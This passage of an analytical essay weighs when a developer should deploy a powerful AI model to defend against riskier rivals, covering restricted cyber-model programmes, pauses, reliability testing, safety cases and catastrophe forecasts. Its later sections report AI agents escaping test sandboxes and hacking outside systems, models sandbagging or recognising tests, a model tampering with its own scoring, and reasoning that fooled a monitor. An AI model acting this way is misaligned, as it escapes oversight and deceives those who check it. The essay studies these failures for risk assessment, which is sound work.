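OpenAI gave a slightly different reason for its programme, Daybreak. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it said that defenders needed advanced AI before attackers used it at scale, and did not cite careless developers. The programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue removes some guardrails on general-purpose models for approved defenders, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for hacking tasks, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. In an internal test, GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95% of advanced requests, including requests to develop chains of exploits, compared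 with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires legal declarations from them. It acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". It advised customers to run the models in isolated environments and test the boundaries regularly, which leaves part of the containment to them.

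None of these three announcements gives a probability of failure or estimates how much the release would reduce the danger from other developers. They give reasons to think both the risk and the benefit exist, but an outsider couldn't use them to work out whether the release lowered the total risk.

Restricting access works better against misuse than against misalignment. Vetting users keeps the model away from criminals, and a smaller group of users gives thieves fewer targets. But a misaligned model can pursue its own goals even while working for a bank's security team. Limiting what the model can access and closely monitoring what it does matter more against misalignment than restricting who can use it.

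OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly but restricted some of its cyber features. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI judged that the model, given suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing it at every stage. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. It also reported that OpenAI had designed its additional safety work to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The deployment is therefore broad despite the limits on cyber features, and its safety still depends on the safeguards that keep those abilities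 out of general use.

Astra's arrival bears on Anthropic's forecast as well. Within three months of the June announcement, a competitor had a model with similar abilities, by its own description. But the competitor didn't release those abilities without safeguards, which was the other half of the danger. A developer that estimates rival risk from capabilities alone will set it too high when the rival is careful. (OpenAI isn't the hardest case, of course. A developer with weaker safeguards or nothing to lose might behave differently.)

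Narrow releases also tend to widen. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months. In October it opened three levels of access to qualifying security professionals, and it expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the most advanced tools. OpenAI decided to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue. There are good reasons to expand, since the first group left out the least protected organisations. But each expansion is another deployment, so the developer should compare the added risk with the added protection, without counting benefits that earlier users already have.

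A cautious developer can make a deployment easier to reverse by keeping the model on its own servers. The US government has issued a directive to suspend all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and such an order would achieve little if customers held their own copies. Even then, nobody can withdraw an exploit the model has already revealed, and switching off the model helps only if people notice the failure in time and the model hasn't copied itself elsewhere.

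### Changing what rivals do

A merger could remove a source of danger. Suppose one reckless developer accounts for 0.8 percentage points of a 1% monthly hazard. If the deployer merged with it and applied its own safety rules to both companies, *h* would fall to 0.2%. With λ at 10%, the best time to deploy would be when the deployer's own probability of failure was 2% rather than 9.1%. But a reckless developer has little reason to accept those rules, and a merger with a careful one removes much less danger.

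OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised something similar without a merger. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of a trigger. This "stop and assist" clause is a rare case of a company offering to give up a race. If every leading developer made and kept the same promise, much of the pressure to hurry would disappear.

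But rivals can't rely much on the promise. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no outside judge of whether another project was close enough or careful enough. If two companies each thought they were the more careful one, each would expect the other to stop. OpenAI was still competing in 2026, when it released Astra five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

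Governments can impose limits that companies won't accept voluntarily. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, thought that a long, global and well-enforced pause that also covered some computing hardware production would reduce the risk significantly. He was much less sure about a pause in the West alone. Hardware would keep improving, so developers could catch up faster afterwards, and work might move to countries with laxer rules.

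Christiano also thought that very good safety policies, backed by international regulation, might cut the risk tenfold. A commenter replied that alignment might be so hard that a few more years wouldn't make that much difference, and expected a strong treaty to cut the risk only from about 60% to 50%. Christiano answered that good policies would impose a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult.

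Their disagreement greatly affects how safe the deployment must be. Suppose the rival risk is 60% without an agreement, and deployment would bring it down to 5% with or without one. If an agreement has already cut the rival risk to 50%, deploying reduces the overall risk only if the deployment's own probability of failure is below 47%. If the agreement has cut the rival risk tenfold, to 6%, that threshold falls to about 1%.

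A limited release may push governments to act. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that news of the model appeared to make the Trump administration rethink its position on AI regulation. If that leads to binding rules for every developer, it could reduce the risk from rivals more than the patches do, but one government rethinking its position is still far short of such rules.

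Companies also began to talk openly about slowing down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay's aim and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

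Evaluators could make these companies' systems less dangerous and would give each company better evidence about the other. But the companies' shared commitment was to admit evaluators, which did not oblige either of them to slow down. A deployer would be wrong to treat such a pledge as if development had already slowed. Some promises also depend on what competitors do, as parts of Anthropic's safety policy now do, so if one company withdrew its promise, several others could lapse.

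OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence that the risk from rivals can change. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its research systems from running advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored that work piece by piece. It said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. In August it delayed Astra after tests revealed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and announced a two-week pause in some of its training. In September it paused more training after another agent got around its network restrictions.

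A competitor that had estimated the danger from OpenAI in June would have needed a new estimate by October, though it isn't obvious whether the new one should have been higher or lower. The pauses lowered the immediate danger and suggested that OpenAI would make large sacrifices for safety, but the incidents that led to them suggested that its systems were harder to contain than anyone had assumed. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. A deployer can infer little from OpenAI's behaviour about developers that have had no such incidents, or that would hide them.

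### When agreements fail or come too late

Agreements can also make matters worse. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Signatories might move their work into secret programmes, or an exemption for national security might shift development from civilian companies to the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively afterwards.

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer alone relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. If the reasons for caution are clear enough by then, the competitor might agree to stop too. But he put the present lead at only a few months, which leaves little time for such a pause. For two countries that are about equally advanced, he suggested suspending large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to verify that the biggest AI centres are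 idle.

Negotiation takes time, and the risk from waiting depends on how close the rivals are to building dangerous AI. Suppose a deployer's safety work has stalled with an 8% chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe, while its rivals have a 1% chance of causing one each month until it deploys. Six months of talks carry a 5.8% chance of a catastrophe. If the talks succeed, the rivals stop and the deployer doesn't need to deploy. If they fail, it deploys six months late, and the total risk is 13.4% instead of 8%. Talking first is better only if the talks have at least a 71% chance of succeeding.

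If the rivals are further behind and their hazard is only 0.2% a month, a 14% chance of success is enough to justify talks. Delaying for talks therefore adds the least risk before anyone has a dangerous system, but that is also when companies and governments have the least evidence that they need an agreement. Bostrom warned that a pause taken too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it matters. A developer that negotiates later can reduce the risk from the delay by giving defenders a narrow version of its system during the talks, as long as that version adds less risk than it removes.

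## Estimating the chance that one's own system fails

Every calculation so far has treated the own-failure probability, *f*, as known, but the developer has to estimate it. The most direct evidence is how the system behaves in tests.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with the same probability *p*. The chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −2.996.) So after *n* trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. To establish a bound of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

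That bound applies to one trial, whereas *f* covers a whole deployment. If the deployed system will carry out a million tasks, keeping the total chance of failure below 1% means keeping the chance per task below 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300 million clean trials. For any number of tasks, a developer that wants a 1% bound on the deployment needs 300 times as many clean trials as the system will have tasks.

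Aircraft engineers have faced this problem too. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a flight system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. With one copy running, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear. With 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years, and the paper notes that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

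They also examined a possible shortcut, in which a developer fixes each bug as it appears, plots how fast the failure rate falls, and extends the line. In one experiment, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 bugs, but the last bug would appear so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years of testing. For five other programs from the same experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

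*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with the observer's prior beliefs. If the observer starts with no useful beliefs, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. By the same formula, a 99% chance of completing a deployment without failure would require a failure-free test 99 times as long as the deployment. Someone who wanted a median time to failure of a million hours, but could test for only a thousand, would have to believe in the million-hour figure before testing began.

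Most of the confidence therefore has to come from sources other than the tests, such as the developer's record with earlier systems. If *n* earlier products of the same method all succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a chance of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The problem is worse for an AI company, which usually releases a new model because it can do things the old ones couldn't.

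Fixing a fault can introduce a new one, and the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it again for a long time. An AI developer that retrains its model after finding bad behaviour has a different model, so it has to build up much of its running time again.

Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently. The amount of testing needed depends on how many inputs the system handles while in use, so such a system can be tested much faster than it runs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could check a system that receives one input a month against the aviation target in 16 days. This makes testing more practical for narrow uses of AI in which the system makes a small number of separate decisions. But somebody also has to judge whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

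Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheaper computing since 1993 had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought their basic message still held, because even with enough trials, one can doubt whether the simulation is realistic and whether the method for judging its results can be trusted. They also denied having ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence one wants.

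### Why AI systems strain the conditions

An AI company can easily run 30,000 trials, but making them independent and representative is hard. Thirty thousand variations on 50 scenarios may provide little more information than the 50 scenarios would, since a model that handles one version of a situation well will probably handle the next version well for the same reason. Copies of a model aren't independent either, because an unusual circumstance that makes one copy misbehave will probably affect every copy that encounters it.

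*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a system can pass its tests and still fail in use. First, the conditions may change. For example, millions of users together may put more effort into defeating the safeguards than the testers did. Karnofsky's King Lear problem is an extreme case of such a change. Second, the system may respond catastrophically to an input that is too rare to come up in testing but common enough to come up in deployment.

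Developers can't wait for catastrophes to find out how often they happen, so they count smaller incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic reported that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

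That is useful evidence about a real and fairly frequent kind of misbehaviour. At a rate just under 0.01%, a million completions would contain almost a hundred attempts. But the rate can't be converted into *f*, because nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe, or whether the incidents and catastrophes have the same cause. The rate also leaves out any attempts that the monitoring missed.

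The model may also be able to tell that it is being tested. Developers have seen models remark, without prompting, that a scenario looks artificial. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer expect highly capable models to be able to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on tests of dangerous abilities. They add that researchers who found a worrying behaviour in a model have sometimes also found signs that the model was trying to hide it.

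Testing can lower the estimated risk only so far, because a dangerous model might recognise tests and behave well in them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its model is safe, an 8% chance that it is dangerous in a way tests would reveal, and a 2% chance that it is dangerous but recognises every test and behaves well. If the model passes a thorough set of tests, the developer can rule out the second possibility, and the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2.2%. Further tests would leave it at 2.2%, because a model that recognises every test would pass them as reliably as a safe model would.

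To reduce that remainder, the developer needs evidence that a model can't easily fake. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 includes a chapter on its own reliability, with analyses of the model's internal state and a check for sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging or evasion of oversight. This is reassuring to the extent that researchers can interpret the model's internal state, but there is no agreed error rate for their interpretations to use in a calculation.

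### Turning evidence into a safety case

Since tests alone can't show that the chance of failure is small, developers must also explain why the system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Clymer and colleagues note that six industries in the UK use them. In their version for AI, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of deployment is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

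The developer first describes the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as the model copying itself to another server. It then states its assumptions about the setting, breaks the system into parts, and argues that no part could cause one of those outcomes alone and that the parts won't cause one in combination. The developer can give each claim a probability and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate, although Clymer and colleagues treat this step as optional.

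"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" sorts safety arguments by what makes the system safe. An inability argument is that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe even with no restrictions. A control argument is that the restrictions would stop the system even if it tried to cause one. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause a catastrophe but won't. A deference argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems that people have reason to believe.

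Inability arguments, which claim that a system is too weak to do serious harm, are the best established. They help least with a defensive deployment, because a system strong enough to restrain other developers' systems is probably strong enough to do such harm. The developer can still use a control argument, in which testers assume that the model is hostile and look for the best way it could get past the safeguards. The great advantage of this argument is that it doesn't rely on the model showing its real intentions in tests. But it weakens as the deployment gives the system more power. Clymer and colleagues expect developers of very capable systems to fall back on arguments that the system is trustworthy, which they think will probably need fundamental advances in research.

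Combining the parts is also difficult, because a capable model would choose when to act and might try to seize control only after finding a weakness in the safeguards. Suppose a developer puts a 2% chance on its model trying and a 5% chance on the safeguards failing to stop an attempt. Multiplying these gives 0.1%, exactly the example threshold. But if the safeguards would fail against half of the attempts the model actually makes, the figure is 1%.

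Littlewood and Strigini reported that, in experiments, having separate teams write several versions of a program improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Software engineers had hoped that the versions' errors would rarely coincide. An AI monitor trained in much the same way as the model it watches could easily miss the cases where that model fails.

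A well-organised safety case can also persuade evaluators when it shouldn't, because the developer writes it and they may not notice a danger it leaves out. Clymer and colleagues cite the inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that evaluators concentrate on how the system could fail. They recommend that independent experts write a risk case against each AI deployment, and that evaluators read it alongside the safety case. An independent risk case would be especially valuable for a defensive deployment, where the developer already believes that delay is dangerous.

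### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report giving a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster really gives that chance on the condition that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the soundness of the argument, the probability that matters is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

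Suppose a developer's safety case concludes that *f* is 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the case contains a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility that the case is sound contributes 99% of 1 in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. The total is therefore about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. Improving the claim from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would reduce the total by only about 1%, while halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

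Ord and colleagues had no direct data on how often risk assessments are flawed, so they looked at error rates in comparable work. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can be fatal.

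"Probing the Improbable" recommends estimating separately the chance that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. Its main example is the safety of particle colliders, where the theory is physics that has passed a great many tests. AI developers have no comparable theory of what goals a given training process will produce, so a 1% chance of a flaw looks too low for their estimates. If a developer claims that *f* is 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that its reasoning is flawed and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is about 1.1%.

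Ord and colleagues agreed that, in general, a flaw in an argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than claimed, but when the claimed figure is tiny, almost any other figure is higher. They answered the objection that the exercise is hopeless because no argument is certain by pointing out that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being flawed and either would support the 1-in-a-million figure, both would fail only once in 10,000 cases, and the total risk would drop to about 2 in a million. An AI developer would gain much less from two arguments that both rely on the model having behaved honestly in tests.

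The formula's answer depends mostly on the risk of failure if the safety argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. A pessimist who puts that risk at 50% gets a 1 in 200 chance of failure from the same safety case. The formula is better for showing how low a figure a developer can credibly claim than for estimating the actual risk.

### The Shuttle and the reactor study

The Space Shuttle programme shows how engineering estimates of rare disasters can go wrong. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, found that estimates at NASA and its contractors of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that if the chance were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for almost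 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about 1 in a million on the managers' estimate and 39% on the engineers'. But the 24 flights before *Challenger* was lost gave little evidence about which estimate was right, because by the rule of three they were consistent with any risk up to about 12% per flight. Feynman particularly criticized NASA for treating earlier flights that survived damage to the rocket seals as evidence that the damage was acceptable.

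The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was much more careful. Its analysts traced the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could melt a reactor core, gave each step a probability, and estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but said the stated margins of error were far too narrow. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island.

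The Lewis group nevertheless thought the method was valuable, and the accident at Three Mile Island gave it some support. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator errors as important routes to a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident. The study was better at identifying sources of risk than at estimating the total risk. An AI developer should expect at least as much trouble estimating its own total, because reactor analysts had failure records for valves and pumps, while nobody has comparable records for training processes that give a model the wrong goals.

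### What "very low" commits a developer to

AI developers mostly describe this risk in words. In early 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions was "very low but not negligible". In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that catastrophic risks from deploying Opus 4.8 "remain low" given its precautions. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, the company rated Opus 5's alignment risk "very low" and its chemical and biological risk "low but still not negligible".

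In September Anthropic changed the rating for alignment risk to "low" in its system card for Opus 5.5. It deserves credit for publishing a less flattering rating for a model it was about to sell. But a reader can't tell how much the risk went up or where the boundary between ratings is. Earlier cards had already reported increases without changing the label, so the new rating might reflect a small increase that crossed the boundary or a tenfold rise.

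Anthropic would commit itself to more if it defined the words as ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, uses "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10%. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe would be alarming, and Anthropic presumably means something much smaller, but one reader might take "very low" as 1 in 10,000 and another as 2%. The difference matters for a defensive deployment because a 2% risk is below the 5.9% break-even probability in the main example but above the 0.6% that applied once the deployer allowed for theft.

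Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is more informative than a label because it sets out the case against sabotage as a series of numbered claims. It begins with what one would expect from earlier models and training incentives, then covers tests of the models' alignment. Outsiders can challenge each claim, but they can't see how much doubt it leaves or how the doubts add up.

Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' safety frameworks as of early 2025 and found that none stated an acceptable level of remaining risk or had a process for estimating it. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, left a company governance body to decide whether a model's safety case was adequate. Most of the frameworks relied on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A finding that a model is below the threshold for helping to create new biological weapons isn't an estimate of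 the probability of catastrophe, even if it is correct, and the test behind it may have missed a capability.

Developers can't reliably estimate their system's chance of failure from time without an accident. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, so the true risk may keep rising while nothing goes badly wrong. He therefore considers the absence of a disaster only modest evidence that the current risk is low. The rule of three doesn't avoid this problem, because it assumes a constant failure rate, and a clean record with weak models is little evidence of how often strong ones will fail.

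### The case for giving a number anyway

Some experienced safety engineers think that assigning probabilities to design faults does more harm than good. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that practitioners they respected thought such numbers were infeasible to establish and tempted people to delude themselves. NASA managers' estimate that a Shuttle flight had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure is a good example of such self-delusion.

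Feynman could expose the disagreement inside NASA because the engineers and the managers had both given figures. If both groups had called the risk "low", they could have gone on believing that they agreed. Collman and colleagues argue that AI companies likewise need a number for sound risk management, even if it is a guess, because others can then criticise it and the company can revise it. They suspect that an honest figure would be too high to justify continued development, which would give the companies a reason not to publish one.

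The case for stating *f*, the probability that the developer's own system fails, is even stronger for a defensive deployment. A developer that deploys because it judges its own failure less likely than the harm it would prevent has already compared two probabilities, at least implicitly, and refusing to state *f* only makes that comparison harder to check.

Stating the argument formally can also help reduce a claim to what the evidence can support. In a 2025 talk, Strigini recalled that in the 1980s his colleague Littlewood asked how Airbus had gone from a requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion flights to a claim that the requirement had been met. Working through such an argument may show that the original claim is outlandish but that a more modest one could be proved if someone collects the evidence the argument requires.

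Researchers are now trying to apply such methods to AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) mention risk identification and analysis techniques that others have adapted from nuclear power and aviation, but describe the use of established methods on frontier AI as still comparatively limited. They found little stable scientific agreement to build on. Experts have forecast the risk of AI catastrophe for the world as a whole, but these forecasts are of little help in estimating the risk from one system in one use.

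A model of *f* might start from a single route to catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer thinks the chance that its system has dangerous goals despite passing its tests is between 0.5% and 10%. If the system has such goals, the chance that it finds an opportunity to act on them during the deployment is between 20% and 90%, and the chance that the safeguards then fail is between 5% and 80%. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.005%, and multiplying the high ends gives 7.2%. The developer can't conclude from a range that wide that the deployment clears a 5.9% bar, but it can use the breakdown to decide what to study next. The uncertainty about the safeguards changes the result by a factor of 16, more than the uncertainty about opportunity does, and red teams can test the safeguards directly, so testing them is a sensible use of the next month.

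The model would still leave out every route to failure that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) considers this the central obstacle. Regulators of a new drug know what liver damage looks like and only have to estimate how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, analysts can't list the possible disasters, and people tend to imagine future disasters as repeats of ones they have already seen.

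Carpenter and colleagues take their remedy from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, in a scenario that specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write similarly detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and an independent team of underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost, and that both teams repeat the exercise as the technology changes. They think detail can restrain alarm as well as complacency, because an implausible disaster looks less likely once somebody has to explain every step.

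An insurer's guess about Atlanta is no more testable than a developer's guess about its own model, at least until the event happens. But once someone writes down a scenario that nobody had imagined, the developer can turn it into a test, a safeguard or a line in the safety case. A developer preparing a defensive deployment could pay an outside team to write such scenarios about its own system, and have different people, with no stake in the launch, estimate their probabilities.

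## Estimating rivals' risk and comparing two uncertain figures

A developer can at least test its own system, but the rival risk, *r*, and the remaining rival risk, *s*, concern systems it usually can't examine. To estimate *r* and *s*, the developer would have to know what its rivals can build, how well their safeguards work, when they will have a dangerous system running, and how they will react if it deploys first.

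Even capabilities, which companies advertise, can be hard to estimate, because a rival's strongest model may not be on sale. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible for the July break-in. A competitor that tracked only OpenAI's products would have missed that model. Public claims can also make a rival look more advanced than it is. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies struggle to measure even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had established whether the model needed them.

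Rivals' safeguards are harder to see. An outsider can ask a model for something dangerous and see whether it refuses, but learns little from this about what the company filtered out of the training data or how it monitors the model internally. A deployer that ignores the safeguards it can't see will overestimate its rivals' risk and set its own safety bar too low.

Anthropic has already misjudged the timing of a rival's progress. OpenAI claimed hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's best model well before Anthropic had expected a rival to have them.

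Rivals' reactions are the hardest part to estimate, because a developer that deploys sees what its rivals do next but not what they would have done otherwise. It therefore can't check its estimate of the protection, even afterwards. Reactions can be large. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records, found that its models had also broken into outside systems, and tightened its security. OpenAI made a rival's work safer by publishing a report, without deploying anything.

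### The containment failures of 2026

Although OpenAI had tested the isolated environment in which its agents ran that July, the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws in a piece of supporting software. In late May, a team inside the company had noticed an agent getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand what this meant. OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its training and internal work, but not in these evaluations. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

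A misconfigured test environment had left Anthropic's models connected to the internet, so they didn't have to escape. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress noted in a letter that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. In August Anthropic found another incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

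During those two days, anyone counting known break-ins would have concluded that Anthropic was the safer company, although at least two of its own break-ins had already happened. A developer with no known incidents may have good safeguards, or may not have looked for any incidents.

Anthropic also had to correct its July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic said it should not have relied on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about the harm they might do. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of its newer monitors would have missed the most serious case,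 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a much simpler gap. For eleven months, until April 2026, the contractor chats had lacked a safeguard against helping people build biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this itself, but it had been wrong about its own safeguards, which it should have known better than any other part of a comparison with rivals.

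These failures are strong evidence that a developer can sincerely believe its system is contained and be wrong, but much weaker evidence that either company was close to causing a catastrophe. Both companies were running models with reduced safeguards to measure the models' hacking abilities. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to evade oversight.

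The incidents also don't show which company is safer. OpenAI's agents cooperated through an improvised message board, while each of Anthropic's acted alone. The difference might come from better training at Anthropic or from the different tests. To study the role of training, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring, while the company's released models misbehaved less. Anthropic suspects that its efforts to remove such tasks had prevented worse incidents. The experiment supports that explanation, but it compared only Anthropic's models, so it can't show that they are safer than OpenAI's.

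Outside investigators could make a fairer comparison if they had equal access to OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May. Anthropic has promised METR access to records from outside the period of its incidents. To rank Google or Meta alongside them, a deployer would need comparable records from those companies.

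### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

A deployer with so little evidence about particular rivals might turn to forecasts for the whole world. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade one another. The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The last column shows the break-even probability for a deployment that would cut the rival risk by a quarter, using each estimate as the rival risk.

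| Forecasters | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | 3.3% |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 0.8% |
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 0.1% |

A deployer with a 0.5% chance of failure would therefore go ahead if it trusted the median expert and hold back if it trusted the median superforecaster. Other estimates vary just as much. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, while Karnofsky put the odds of a takeover in his scenario at 10% or more.

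The tournament's forecasts are out of date, because participants made them almost four years before the failures described above. Even a new forecast of the same kind wouldn't measure *r*. It would include the danger from the deployer's own system and leave out catastrophes that people survive. It would also cover the rest of the century, but the deployer needs a figure for the years its deployment could affect.

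Such a forecast also includes the effect of any precautions the forecasters expect people to take. If astronomers were sure that engineers would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they could put the chance of extinction from asteroids near zero, but someone would still need to deflect them. A reader made this point in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the essay that reports the tournament's figures. A low forecast may likewise depend on a careful developer intervening, and then that developer can't cite it as a reason to stay out.

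Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think nobody should base public policy on these probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Physicists can calculate the danger from large asteroids because they understand impacts and have seen thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI development will go. They argue that without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only guess. They found that the tournament's participants had mostly explained their estimates with speculation that anyone might offer.

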